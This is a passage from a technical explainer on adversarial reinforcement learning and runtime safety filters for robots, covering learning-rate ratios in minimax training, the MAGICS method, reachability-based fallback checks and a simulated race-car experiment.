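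θ changes at the rate θ + ψ
ψ changes at the rate −τ(θ + ψ/2)

A linear system of this kind converges to the origin exactly when the determinant of its matrix is positive and its trace is negative. Here the determinant is τ/2 and the trace is 1 − τ/2, so training is stable only for τ above 2. For the ratios in the table, the weights spiral around the origin.

| Ratio τ | Distance from the origin after one full turn |
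|---|---|
| 1 | about 11 times as large |
| 1.5 | 2.5 times as large |
| 2 | unchanged |
| 3 | 27% of what it was |
| 4 | 9% of what it was |

When the controller and adversary learn at equal rates, training moves away from the correct solution, and when the adversary learns twice as fast (τ = 2), training cycles forever. With ψ held at 0, J equals θ²/2, so moving θ away from 0 in either direction looks like an improvement to the controller. Only the adversary's response turns that move into a loss, and a slow adversary responds too late. Training with finite steps needs a slightly higher ratio to converge. If the controller's step size is 0.01, τ must exceed about 2.02.

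Equal rates can also converge to the wrong answer. Suppose the controller maximises −J instead and the adversary minimises it. With θ at 0 the score is −ψ²/4, so the origin is the least harmful choice the adversary has. Yet the trace is now τ/2 − 1, so training at equal rates settles there, and it moves away from the origin only if the ratio is above 2. In a safety problem, such a run would look stable while the critic learned values that were too high.

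Both games are parts of examples that Fiez and Ratliff constructed to show why the ratio of learning rates matters (*Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, 2020).

### What a faster adversary guarantees

The origin of the first game is a local minimax point, a notion that Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, defined for games in which one player moves first. At such a point, no small change by the adversary lowers J. No small change by the controller raises it either, once the adversary has made its best small reply. For one weight each, and with subscripts for second derivatives, a point where both gradients vanish qualifies if

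J_ψψ > 0 and J_θθ − J_θψ²/J_ψψ < 0

In the toy game these quantities are 1/2 and 1 − 1/(1/2) = −1, so the origin is a local minimax point. It is not a Nash equilibrium, the usual solution when both players move at once, because that requires that the controller cannot gain by changing θ while the adversary is held fixed. The test for this is J_θθ < 0, but here J_θθ = +1. Local minimax suits a safety game better because the disturbance also moves second in the Isaacs equation.

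Jin and colleagues proved that as the ratio τ grows without limit, the points where training can settle are exactly the local minimax points, apart from some degenerate cases. Fiez and Ratliff showed that a finite τ is enough. Each strict local minimax point (one that passes the test above) has its own threshold τ* above which training that starts nearby converges to it. Any other point that attracts training stops attracting it once τ is large enough.

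For neural networks, nobody can compute the threshold in practice. It is an eigenvalue of a matrix whose number of rows is the product of the two players' weight counts, so two networks with 100,000 weights each would need a matrix with ten billion rows. The matrix must also be evaluated at an equilibrium that is still unknown. Engineers therefore choose τ by trial. ISAACS gets a similar effect by updating the controller less often than the adversary, which for small steps is nearly the same as giving the controller a smaller learning rate.

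A higher ratio isn't always better. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) warns that an adversary that converges faster than the controller can produce overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because they describe training near an equilibrium. Early in training, a controller that fails under every disturbance gets little guidance on how to improve.

### MAGICS: the critic moves first

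The two-player theory treats J as a fixed function, but in actor-critic training J comes from a critic that is also learning. Wang and colleagues therefore include the critic as a third player in MAGICS (Minimax Actors Guided by Implicit Critic Stackelberg). In a Stackelberg game, the players commit in order, each anticipating the replies of those who follow. In MAGICS, the critic moves first, the controller second and the adversary last.

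For a given critic, the two actors take gradient steps as in the toy game, with a faster adversary. The critic doesn't simply reduce its loss L with the actors held fixed. It also takes into account how they will respond:

D_ω L = ∇_ω L − h₁ᵀ H⁻¹ h₂

Here ω stands for the critic's weights. H contains the second derivatives of J with respect to both actors' weights, and h₁ contains the rates at which the actors' gradients change with ω. From H and h₁ one can predict how far the actors will move after a small change in the critic. The last factor, h₂, measures how much such a move changes the critic's loss, which depends on the actors because they supply the next inputs in the critic's target.

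A one-weight example shows why the extra term can matter. Let the critic's loss be (ω − 1 − 2θ)², and let the actor's best reply be θ = ω. Substituting that reply gives a loss of (ω + 1)², which is zero at ω = −1. At ω = 0 and θ = 0, the ordinary gradient, which treats θ as fixed, is −2, so the critic's update raises ω and moves it away from the solution. With the extra term, which accounts for how θ changes with ω, the gradient is +2 and the update lowers ω towards −1.

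The extra term requires a lot of computation because it involves solving a linear system with as many unknowns as the two actors have weights. With soft actor-critic, a full MAGICS step takes about 10.5 times as much computation as an ordinary one. Wang and colleagues reduce this to about 1.8 times by replacing H with an empirical Fisher matrix, an approximation built from products of first derivatives. They also use MAGICS with advantage actor-critic (A2C), an algorithm that learns only from fresh experience, where the exact version takes about 5.5 times as much computation as an ordinary step.

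### The convergence theorem and its assumptions

The main theorem of the MAGICS paper is that training converges with probability one to a strict local minimax equilibrium of the three-player game, under these conditions:

- The equilibrium exists, and training starts close enough to it.
- All functions are smooth, the players' gradients change at a bounded rate (they are Lipschitz), and the critic's gradient is bounded.
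- The learning rates shrink over time, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite.
- The critic's learning rate becomes negligible compared with the controller's.
- The adversary's learning rate exceeds the controller's by more than a finite factor τ*.
- The errors in the estimated gradients average zero, whatever happened earlier in training.

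Several of these conditions are hard to meet or check. Nobody can tell beforehand whether random initial weights are close enough to an equilibrium. The fourth condition requires the critic to learn slowest, but ISAACS updates its critic at every gradient step. The Fisher approximation introduces a systematic error into the critic's gradient, so the sixth condition may not hold when that approximation is used.

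Wang and colleagues present convergence for the safety equation as a direct consequence of the general theorem. But the safety target contains min{g′, Q′}, whose slope jumps where g′ = Q′, so the target isn't smooth there. Averaging over many transitions may remove the jump, but the paper contains no argument that it does.

The proof also uses a stronger condition than the definition of equilibrium provides. It assumes that the controller's own curvature is negative (J_θθ < 0 in the one-weight notation), but a local minimax point only needs J_θθ − J_θψ²/J_ψψ to be negative. The toy game is a counterexample, since its origin is a strict local minimax point with J_θθ = +1. Under the stronger condition, the actors are at a strict local Nash equilibrium, and Fiez and Ratliff show that such a point is stable at every ratio of learning rates. Taken literally, the proof therefore covers only cases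 where the adversary doesn't need to learn faster.

This looks like a repairable slip, because the stability of the actors' game depends on Fiez and Ratliff's result, which doesn't use the stronger condition. The paper's definition of equilibrium also seems to contain a sign error. It requires a quantity to be negative, but that quantity equals +1 at the toy game's origin, and Fiez and Ratliff require it to be positive.

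### The tournaments and the tugging test

Wang and colleagues compared three versions of adversarial training: full MAGICS, a version that kept the faster adversary but dropped the critic's extra term, and a version that gave all players the same learning rate. They made every controller play every adversary. In the pendulum game, the controller has to swing a rod upright and hold it within 10° of vertical for more than five seconds while the adversary applies an opposing torque. The table gives the share of games the controller won, with A2C first and soft actor-critic second.

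| Controller | MAGICS adversary | Adversary without extra term | Equal-rate adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGICS | 78.8% / 66.5% | 67.4% / 63.25% | 74.6% / 80.75% |
| Without extra term | 36.4% / 51.5% | 40.6% / 57.5% | 38.2% / 83.0% |
| Equal rates | 59.6% / 61.25% | 58.0% / 60.25% | 53.0% / 80.25% |

The MAGICS controller was the best of the three in five of the six columns of results. The exception was soft actor-critic against the equal-rate adversary, where the version without the extra term won the most games, 83.0%. With A2C, training against a faster adversary without the extra term made the controller worse. It won at most 41% of its games, compared with at least 53% for the equal-rate controller.

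MAGICS did less well at training the adversary. With A2C, its controller lost 21% of its games against the adversary it had trained with and 33% against the one trained without the extra term, so its own adversary was not the worst it could face, even on a task as simple as a pendulum.

The second tournament used Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six controlled joints. The adversary applies torques at the runner's paws, and the score is the reward for running fast.

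| Controller | MAGICS adversary | Adversary without extra term | Equal-rate adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGICS | 972 / 1,444 | 968 / 1,459 | 1,122 / 1,557 |
| Without extra term | 316 / 1,218 | 285 / 1,207 | 326 / 1,229 |
| Equal rates | 361 / 990 | 336 / 1,017 | 409 / 1,021 |

Here the MAGICS controller earned the most reward against every adversary. Against the MAGICS adversary, it earned about 2.7 times as much as the equal-rate controller when training used A2C, and about 1.5 times as much when training used soft actor-critic, the algorithm ISAACS builds on. With A2C, the adversary trained without the extra term held all three controllers to slightly lower rewards than the MAGICS adversary did, but these differences are small compared with the spread between runs. The extra term produced clearly better controllers in these games but no consistent improvement in the adversaries. Both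 tournaments used ordinary rewards, so they test the training method and not the accuracy of a safety value.

For the hardware test, Wang and colleagues trained one fallback policy with MAGICS and another with ISAACS for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with a 36-dimensional state. Each policy trained for 1.5 million steps in simulation, with tugs of up to 50 N. A person then pulled each robot from different angles while a safety filter used the learned value and policy to try to keep it from falling. The MAGICS robot stayed up for the full 25 seconds, with a peak force above 120 N. The ISAACS robot fell, although its peak force was lower.

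The paper describes one such session for each policy and reports no failure rate. A single success is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any failure rate up to 95%. The person also didn't pull both robots the same way, so the timing or angle of the tugs may explain part of the difference. Forces above 50 N lie outside the set D used in training, so neither robot's behaviour under them can confirm or refute a guarantee for that set.

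A more demanding test is to freeze the controller and train a new adversary against it. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) scores controllers this way on four simulated tasks, with five training runs per method. Its own method, which penalizes inconsistency in the critic to stabilize training, scored highest on all four. This test reveals weaknesses that old adversaries miss, but it still depends on how well the new adversary trains.

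### Later work on cost and convergence

The inverse of H is the most fragile part of a MAGICS-style gradient, because when H is nearly singular, small sampling errors can become huge errors in the critic's update. *Bilevel Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses this for a single actor and its critic by using the Nyström method, which approximates a large matrix from a sample of its columns. The paper proves convergence in polynomial time with high probability, but only when the critic's objective is linear in its parameters. It also reverses the order of play, with the actor leading and the critic following, so the choice of leader is not settled.

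*Efficient Morphology-Control Co-Design via Stackelberg Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the leader-follower idea to designing a robot's body and controller together. It replaces the follower's second derivatives with a measure of how much the follower's policy changes, which avoids directions with the wrong curvature, and adds a multiple λ of the identity matrix before inverting. Increasing λ moves the result from the leader's full gradient towards the ordinary gradient, trading accuracy for stability.

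The two-timescale part is more widely used because it takes almost no extra work to add. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a faster-learning follower to learn from human preferences, and Oh and colleagues use a faster-learning adversary to train their quadruped filter.

Some more restricted games have convergence guarantees that don't depend on starting near an equilibrium. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) proves convergence to a Nash equilibrium for an idealised version of its training. The proof relies on a penalty that makes the updates a contraction by keeping the adversary's traffic behaviour close to a reference distribution. The penalty also discourages rare and extreme attacks, so the equilibrium is not the worst case over a set D.

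In November 2026, *Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation Against an Adaptive Adversary* still described the convergence of robust adversarial reinforcement learning as understood for linear-quadratic systems, which have linear dynamics and quadratic costs. The paper proves a global bound for its own problem, in which an adversary chooses the types of incoming requests. The bound allows for persistent errors in the critic and the policy updates. Both settings differ greatly from a walking robot that makes and breaks contact with the ground.

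### Why a local equilibrium does not certify safety

An adversary at a local equilibrium has no better attack nearby, but it may have a much better one further away. Jin and colleagues give a game that shows how this can mislead the controller. With the sign reversed and 1.2 added so that it reads like a safety value, it is

J = 1.2 + cos ψ − 0.2θψ

with θ between −1 and 1, and ψ between −2π and 2π. At θ = 0 the adversary has two equally good attacks, ψ = π and ψ = −π, and both leave J at 0.2. This is the best the controller can guarantee, so it is safe.

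Gradient training can't stay there. If the adversary is at π, the controller can raise J by lowering θ until it reaches −1. The adversary then adjusts to about 2.94, where J is about 0.81 and no small change in the attack lowers it. This pair is a local minimax point at the edge of the allowed range. But the other attack, now at about −3.34, lowers J to −0.45. Training started from a safe controller and converged to an unsafe one, while J against the current attack rose from 0.2 to 0.81.

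*Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) describes a local minimax point as the result of "infinitesimal robust optimization", in which the first player protects itself only against tiny changes by the second. Finding the global solution is NP-hard in general.

Oh and colleagues prove that if their adversary is locally optimal, an input that passes their filter's test against it also passes against every adversary network with sufficiently similar weights. But real wind isn't generated by such a network, and the set D may contain gusts that none of these networks would produce.

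Even with the best possible adversary, an equilibrium would not guarantee safety at every state in the claimed set, because the actors improve the critic's mean estimate over states in the replay buffer. A large gain in common states can outweigh a failure in a rare one. The critic's loss can also be well above zero at a minimum, in which case the actors are optimizing inaccurate estimates. And the theorem allows an equilibrium in which the robot always falls, if no small change to the controller would keep it upright.

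MAGICS also differs from the Isaacs equation in the order of moves. In the equation, the controller and adversary choose their actions anew at each state, whereas in MAGICS the controller commits to a whole policy and the adversary responds with a whole policy of its own. Wang and colleagues note that the two kinds of equilibrium coincide only in special circumstances.

*Turning Safety into Competence* tests a filter trained with MAGICS in simulated games between two quadrupeds and on a real robot against a human opponent. In simulation, robots that trained and played with the filter avoided safety violations in about 88% of games in one version and 90% in the other. The real robot stayed safe in eight of ten trials as attacker and nine of ten as defender. The failures may come from the critic, the adversary, the filter's search for a safe input or differences between simulation and reality,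 and convergence of the training would not rule out any of these causes. For a certificate, Oh and colleagues therefore refer to separate checks, either statistical tests after training or simulations of the fallback policy while the robot is running.

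## How a runtime check restores a guarantee

A learned safety value has to be right at every state the machine might reach. A runtime check only has to establish that one plan, starting from the machine's current state, avoids failure under every disturbance in D, and it repeats this with a new plan at each control step. Hsu and colleagues built such a check around the fallback policy that ISAACS trains, and their guarantee depends only on the check.

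### Why the controller may be learned and the adversary may not

A state is safe if some controller avoids failure for every disturbance, so finding one such controller is enough to prove safety. The learned fallback policy is such a controller if it keeps the machine out of F for every disturbance, however it was trained and even if a better policy exists. If the policy fails this check, the filter rejects the task input, which at worst is unnecessarily cautious. Testing against a single disturbance cannot prove that the policy is safe against all of them, however well the adversary was trained.

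The car with unreliable brakes shows both kinds of error. At 6 m/s it needs 6 m to stop in the worst case. Suppose a badly trained fallback policy brakes at 3 m/s² instead of 4. The worst disturbance then reduces its braking to 2 m/s², so the simulated car needs 9 m to stop and the filter intervenes about 3 m too early. A weak adversary, like the earlier one that found only half of the allowed brake loss, makes the filter accept distances from which the real car can hit the wall.

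Hsu and colleagues therefore use the learned controller to propose the plan, but they check that plan against the whole set D instead of the learned adversary.

### Building a plan and checking it

At each control step, the task policy proposes an input. The filter simulates one step with that input and then H steps with the fallback policy, all with the disturbance set to zero. This produces planned states x̄₀, x̄₁, … up to step H + 1, where x̄₀ is the current state, and planned inputs ū₀, ū₁, … up to step H.

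The real machine will drift off this plan because the real disturbance isn't zero. Running the neural policy again from wherever the machine ends up may not help, since nothing ensures that the network steers neighbouring states towards each other. The filter therefore adds a tracking controller, which corrects the planned input in proportion to the deviation:

u = ūₖ + Kₖ(x − x̄ₖ)

The gains Kₖ come from the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard method that weighs the size of the deviations against the size of the corrections. LQR needs linear dynamics, so the filter first linearises f: near each planned state, it replaces f with its first-order approximation. The deviation δ = x − x̄ then follows

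δₖ₊₁ = Aₖδₖ + Bₖdₖ + eₖ

Here Aₖ determines how much of a deviation remains after one corrected step, Bₖ determines how much a disturbance adds, and eₖ is the error of the linear approximation.

The filter doesn't know which disturbances will occur, so it tracks all possible deviations at once. Let Rₖ be a set that contains every deviation possible at step k. Then

Rₖ₊₁ = AₖRₖ ⊕ BₖD ⊕ Eₖ

Here ⊕ denotes the Minkowski sum, the set of all sums of one element from each set, and Eₖ is a box that contains every possible value of eₖ. The recursion starts from R₁ = B₀D because the machine is exactly on the plan at step 0. This start omits the linearisation error of the first step, which is zero only if the disturbance enters the dynamics linearly. Adding Rₖ to the planned state x̄ₖ gives a set that contains the forward-reachable set at step k.

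Hsu and colleagues represent these sets as zonotopes, shapes made by adding line segments together, because the Minkowski sum of two zonotopes is easy to compute by joining their lists of segments. The method needs no grid over the state space, so it avoids the exponential computation that the exact solution requires.

The check has two conditions. First, the set x̄ₖ ⊕ Rₖ must stay clear of F at every step, with an allowance for the machine's own size. Second, the planned input plus every correction the tracking controller might make must stay within the actuators' limits. A plan that already brakes at full force fails the second condition if any correction requires harder braking. The filter can scale Kₖ down to avoid this, but weaker corrections let the deviations grow.

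If both conditions hold at every step, the filter lets the task input through and stores the plan. Otherwise it rejects the task input and carries out the next step of the last certified plan, with the tracking correction. (The paper's formula for this case contains only the correction, but its definition of the tracking policy shows that the formula should also include the planned input.) If the stored plan runs out before the filter certifies a new one, the filter applies the neural fallback policy directly and the guarantee no longer holds.

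### A case in one dimension

Suppose a cart's deviation from its planned position changes by the correction plus a disturbance of at most 0.1 m per step. The tracking controller removes half the deviation at each step, and the dynamics are exactly linear. If r is the largest possible deviation in either direction, then

r(next) = 0.5r + 0.1 with tracking
r(next) = r + 0.1 without tracking

and both start at 0.1 m.

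| Step | With tracking | Without tracking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 m | 0.1 m |
| 2 | 0.15 m | 0.2 m |
| 3 | 0.175 m | 0.3 m |
| 4 | 0.1875 m | 0.4 m |
| 5 | 0.194 m | 0.5 m |

Without tracking, the disturbance adds 0.1 m to the deviation at every step. Tracking keeps the deviation below 0.2 m however long the plan is, because at 0.2 m the correction would remove the same 0.1 m that the disturbance adds.

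Suppose the plan keeps a clearance of 0.18 m from an obstacle throughout. Without tracking, it fails the check at step 2, but with tracking it first fails at step 4, by less than a centimetre. A filter with H = 2 checks only three steps, so it would accept the tracked plan, while one with H = 3 would reject it. At a clearance of 0.2 m or more, the tracked plan passes at any length.

The actuators can be the tighter limit. The correction is half the deviation, so it can reach 0.05 m at step 1, 0.075 m at step 2 and 0.0875 m at step 3. If the planned inputs leave room for only 0.08 m of correction, the plan fails at step 3.

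Linearisation error loosens the bound on the deviation r further because the error usually grows with r. If the error can be as large as 0.5r², the bound levels off at about 0.28 m instead of 0.2 m. If it can be as large as r², the bound never levels off and passes 1 m at step 13. The real cart might still stay close to its plan, but the filter could no longer prove it. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the same accumulation of error in filters that propagate reachable sets online. The accumulation makes these filters switch to the fallback too early, which limits how much the machine can use its better controller.

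### The theorem and its proof

Hsu and colleagues prove that if the fallback policy's own plan passes the check at the starting state, the filter keeps the machine out of F for at least H + 1 steps, whatever sequence of disturbances from D occurs.

To prove it, suppose a plan has just passed the check. After the first input, the next state lies in x̄₁ ⊕ R₁ for every d in D, and this set doesn't touch F because the plan passed. If every later check fails, the filter follows the stored plan with its tracking corrections. By the construction of the sets, the state at step k then lies in x̄ₖ ⊕ Rₖ, and none of these sets touches F through step H + 1. If a later check passes, the filter stores the new plan, and the count of H + 1 steps starts again.

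This argument doesn't rely on the critic or the learned adversary. It relies on the fallback network only for the proposed plan, which the filter has checked, and it holds for any task policy.

### What the theorem needs

The machine must start from a state with a certified plan. If no plan passes the check when the filter is switched on, the theorem doesn't apply, even if the state is safe.

The guarantee holds only if the model f, together with D, covers everything that can happen. If the cart's disturbances reach 0.12 m when D allows 0.1 m, the tracked deviation can approach 0.24 m, and a plan certified with a clearance of 0.2 m can end in a collision. The exact value function depends on D in the same way, so the check removes the risk of learning errors but does not reduce the risk of modelling errors.

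The bound on the linearisation error must hold over the whole of Rₖ, not just near the plan. This assumption is the easiest to neglect in practice. Hsu and colleagues' experiment enlarged D by a fixed allowance instead of deriving such a bound. *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control* (2026) computes provable bounds for the neighbourhood of the planned trajectory, in parallel on a graphics processor. Local bounds are often tighter than a single bound for all states, which leaves the machine more room to move.

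The theorem also assumes that the filter receives the exact current state. If the cart's position sensor can be wrong by 0.05 m, the deviation at step 1 can already be 0.15 m, because the task input does not correct for it.

The computation must also finish within one control period. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction* warns that a late answer compromises the verification. A filter can treat a late answer as a failed check and continue with the stored plan. The delay then restricts the learned policy but does not make the system unsafe, as long as the stored plan lasts.

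Finally, the proof covers only the states at the sampling instants. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* likewise gives its guarantee for sampled states, and extends it to the motion between samples only if the dynamics change smoothly enough and the controller runs fast enough.

### Why the plan should end somewhere safe

A guarantee of H + 1 safe steps does not rule out an unavoidable crash afterward. Suppose the car with unreliable brakes is 15 m from the wall and moving at 12 m/s. It cannot avoid the wall, because even with healthy brakes it needs 18 m to stop. Suppose also that H is 10, there are ten steps a second, and the task policy coasts. The car covers 1.2 m in the first step and another 10.5 m during one second of braking against the worst disturbance. The plan therefore ends after 11.7 m, more than 3 m from the wall, and the check passes. The theorem's claim is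 still true, because the car is safe for the next 1.1 seconds.

In a remark after the theorem, Hsu and colleagues explain how to make the guarantee last indefinitely. This requires engineers to know a robust invariant set T, which is a set outside F where some known controller can keep the machine forever against every disturbance in D. The filter then also requires that, at some step k of the plan, the whole set x̄ₖ ⊕ Rₖ lie inside T. The known controller can take over from that step and keep the machine in T.

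For the car, T can be the states in which it is stopped in front of the wall. Stopping from 12 m/s takes up to 4 seconds and 24 m, so the plan needs at least 40 fallback steps and, with the first coasting step, about 25 m of road. The filter now rejects the state 15 m from the wall. It also has to predict four times as far ahead, which gives the sets Rₖ more time to grow.

T can be much smaller than the safe set because the fallback policy brings the system into it. But T must be large enough to contain the reachable set, which for long plans in the one-dimensional case means extending about 0.2 m to each side of the planned end point. Someone also has to prove that T is invariant. This is trivial for a parked car but considerably harder for a robot that balances on its legs, where T must include the small sways that disturbances cause.

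### Model predictive shielding

Checking a learned fallback by simulation predates ISAACS. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) developed the idea for systems with exactly known dynamics and no disturbance. A state is recoverable if the backup controller takes the system from it to an invariant set within N steps without a failure. The shield simulates one step of the task policy and applies the policy's input if the resulting state is recoverable. Otherwise it applies the backup controller.

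The proof is by induction. If the current state is recoverable, then either the task policy or the backup controller leads to another recoverable state, so the machine never leaves the recoverable states. This guarantees safety forever, but only because the plan must end in an invariant set. With no disturbance, there is only one future to simulate, so the shield needs neither reachable sets nor a tracking controller.

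Bastani splits the backup controller into two parts. A recovery policy, which can be a neural network, brings the machine close to an equilibrium such as standing still. A linear controller then holds it there, and only this second part needs a proof. In an experiment with a pole balanced on a cart, a shield without the recovery policy kept the pole up, but the cart barely moved because it could never leave the small invariant set. With the recovery policy, the cart travelled much further and stayed just as safe. The unshielded policy was also 100% safe over 200 steps, the length it had trained on. Over 1,000 steps, its safety rate dropped to essentially zero, while both shielded versions remained at 100%. The theorem didn't strictly apply to this experiment, because Bastani verified the invariant set for a polynomial approximation of the cart's dynamics.

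*Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) added random disturbances with a known distribution. Its shield simulates many random futures under the backup controller and fits a box around the sampled states at each step. Statistical learning theory then bounds the probability that the real trajectory leaves the boxes. A rare disturbance may still push the state outside them, whereas Rₖ in the ISAACS check has to contain the effects of all possible disturbances.

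Sampling requires many simulations when the required failure probability is low. To keep the chance of failure over 1,000 steps to 1%, a shield can allow a failure probability of only about one in 100,000 at each step. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 simulated rollouts without a failure, at every control step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) avoids sampling by learning the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty estimate with each prediction. It calculates the spread of future states from those estimates. The machine's dynamics need not be known in advance, but the guarantee becomes probabilistic, depends on well-calibrated uncertainty estimates, and still assumes a linear backup controller with a known invariant set.

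### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter searches for its backup plan instead of taking one from a policy. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes a version in which an optimiser looks for N inputs that satisfy all constraints and bring the system into a terminal safe set, with the first input as close as possible to the one the task policy proposed. The filter can therefore adjust an input slightly where the ISAACS filter would replace it.

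If the optimiser finds no such plan at the next step, the filter solves the same problem with a horizon one step shorter. With a perfect model, this shorter problem always has a solution, because the rest of the previous plan is one. If the full-horizon search keeps failing, the horizon shrinks to zero just as the machine arrives in the terminal set.

To allow for model error, the filter tightens the constraints more and more towards the end of the plan. After i steps, the tightening is

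εᵢ = ε(1 − √ρⁱ)/(1 − √ρ)

where ρ measures how quickly feedback can remove a deviation and ε is chosen by the designer. For ρ = 0.25 and ε = 0.1, this gives 0.1, 0.15, 0.175 and so on, the same numbers as the tracked cart. The reasoning is the same too, although this filter needs to know only that a suitable tracking controller exists and never computes one.

Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that for every ε there is some level of model error below which the filter keeps the system safe at all times with the chosen probability, but the theorem doesn't give that level. They picked ρ and ε for their simulated pendulum by running random simulations, so the evidence that these values are valid is statistical. With these values, the limits shrink by about 38% by the end of a 20-step plan. The controller learned to swing the pendulum up in eight episodes without breaking a constraint.

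*Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* (2025) optimises the plan, the feedback corrections and the bound on the linearisation error together. The ISAACS filter sets them one after another, so it can reject a plan when a slightly different one, with gentler turns and a smaller linearisation error, would have passed. Joint optimisation can find the better plan, but it must solve a harder problem within each control period.

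### Switching later, and choosing among fallbacks

Model predictive shielding and the ISAACS filter both assume that the fallback takes over after a single task step. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, show why this can be needlessly strict. A robot approaching a side street may be unable to retreat now but able to retreat easily into the street two seconds later. A filter called gatekeeper therefore searches for the longest time the task policy can run before a safe switch to the fallback. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts every state that model predictive shielding accepts, provided both use the same fallback and gatekeeper's search includes switching after one step.

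One comparison of gatekeeper with model predictive shielding used a simulated corridor, where a fast obstacle as wide as the corridor kept coming through and the robot could hide in a pocket at the side. Gatekeeper left the task policy in charge for 87.5% of the steps, and the robot reached its goal. Model predictive shielding left it in charge for 55.3%, and the robot kept returning to the pocket and never reached the goal. The comparison covers only five trials, without disturbances, of a task that rewards waiting. If the check had to cover every disturbance in a set D, a longer stretch under the task policy would also widen the reachable sets, so gatekeeper's advantage might be smaller.

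*Policy Library CBF* (2026) keeps the early switch but simulates several fallback policies in parallel, so that another manoeuvre is available when the usual one is blocked. It ran in real time on a mobile robot and a quadrotor, though designing a library with enough variety remains an open problem. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) samples whole sequences of inputs and looks for one that ends in an invariant set, such as a safe standstill, so it doesn't need a fallback policy.

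*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* combines a learned fallback with a small certified set around an equilibrium. In simulation, a quadrotor with ten state variables had to fly a loop that would have taken it through a 3 m ceiling. The learned fallback could recover from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for an analytic fallback, which follows a formula instead of a trained network. Near the ceiling, the figures were 69% and 36%. Both versions were safe in all 10,000 test runs, but the quadrotor's typical position error was 0.59 m with the learned fallback and 1.34 m with the analytic one. The better fallback gave the quadrotor more freedom to move, while the safety came from the certified set and the simulated recovery. The guarantee assumes known dynamics and no disturbances, such as gusts of wind.

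## What the race-car experiment measured

Hsu and colleagues tested ISAACS on a simulated race car with five state variables, few enough for a grid solver to compute a near-exact solution, the oracle. They could then compare each learned part with the oracle and attack each filter with the oracle's disturbance policy. The filter with the runtime check never failed, but their choice of starting states made a perfect score easier to achieve.

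### The car and the disturbance

The car is 0.5 m long and 0.2 m wide. It drives on a straight road 1.2 m wide, among five obstacles of its own size. Its state consists of its position along the road p₁, its position across the road p₂, its speed v, its heading ψ and its steering angle σ. The controller chooses an acceleration a of up to 3.5 m/s² in either direction and a steering speed w of up to 5 rad/s. Each state variable has its own disturbance:

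p₁ changes at the rate v cos ψ + d₁
p₂ changes at the rate v sin ψ + d₂
v changes at the rate a + d₃
ψ changes at the rate (v/0.5) tan σ + d₄
σ changes at the rate w + d₅

Each of the five disturbances can take any value between −dₘₐₓ and dₘₐₓ. In the filter tests, Hsu and colleagues set dₘₐₓ to 0.1, which is 0.1 m/s for the two positions, 0.1 m/s² for the speed and 0.1 rad/s for the two angles. The speed disturbance reduces the car's braking by less than 3%. The sideways drift d₂ matters more, because it acts even on a stationary car. A car in the middle of the road has 0.5 m of clearance on each side, so if it stops there, the drift can push it over the edge within five seconds.

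The safety margin g(x) is the smallest of three numbers: the distance from the car's body to the edge of the road, its distance to the nearest obstacle, and π/2 − |ψ|, which becomes negative when the car turns more than 90° away from the direction of the road. The first two are in metres and the third is in radians, so a margin of 0.05 can mean 5 cm of clearance or a heading about 3° short of the 90° limit.

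### Networks, baselines and oracle

The policy networks have three layers of 256 neurons and the critics three layers of 128. The paper gives a total of 69,634 parameters, which is exactly the number in two critics with 12 inputs each (five for the state, two for the control and five for the disturbance), so the total seems to leave out the larger policy networks. The oracle's grid has 91 million values, roughly 1,300 times the number of parameters in the two critics.

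The experiment had two learned baselines. One was trained by ordinary soft actor-critic without disturbance. The other, SAC-DR, used domain randomization and drew its disturbances uniformly from D. SAC-DR and ISAACS both started from a controller trained without disturbance, so their comparison mainly reflects the kind of disturbance used to train each one afterwards. One time step is 0.1 seconds.

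The oracle also has errors, so some disagreements near the boundary of the safe set may come from it and not from the networks. If its grid has the same number of points in every dimension, neighbouring points along the 20 m road are about half a metre apart, which is about the length of the car. The paper doesn't specify how the points are distributed, though, and the grid may well be finer in that direction.

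### Robustness as the disturbance grows

In the first test, Hsu and colleagues ran each controller from 400 random starting states and measured its safe rate, the share of runs that finished without failure. They repeated this for a range of disturbance bounds and averaged over three random seeds. As the bound grew, the safe rates of both baselines fell rapidly. ISAACS controllers trained with larger bounds kept higher safe rates, and the one trained with the largest bound came close to the oracle's controller. The paper plots the safe rates as curves but doesn't list the values.

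The safe rates are meaningful only relative to the oracle's, because in many of the random starts no controller could keep the car safe. Hsu and colleagues drew positions across the full width of the road and headings up to 90° to either side. If they kept every state they drew, part of the car was already off the road in about 37% of them, before counting obstacles. In that case, no controller could have exceeded a safe rate of about 63%.

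The paper takes the benefit of larger training bounds as a sign that the learned adversary approximates the worst case. This benefit shows that training against the adversary helped the controller, but a weaker adversary could have helped too. Comparing the learned adversary with the oracle's would be a more direct test.

### Errors of the critic, the controller and the adversary

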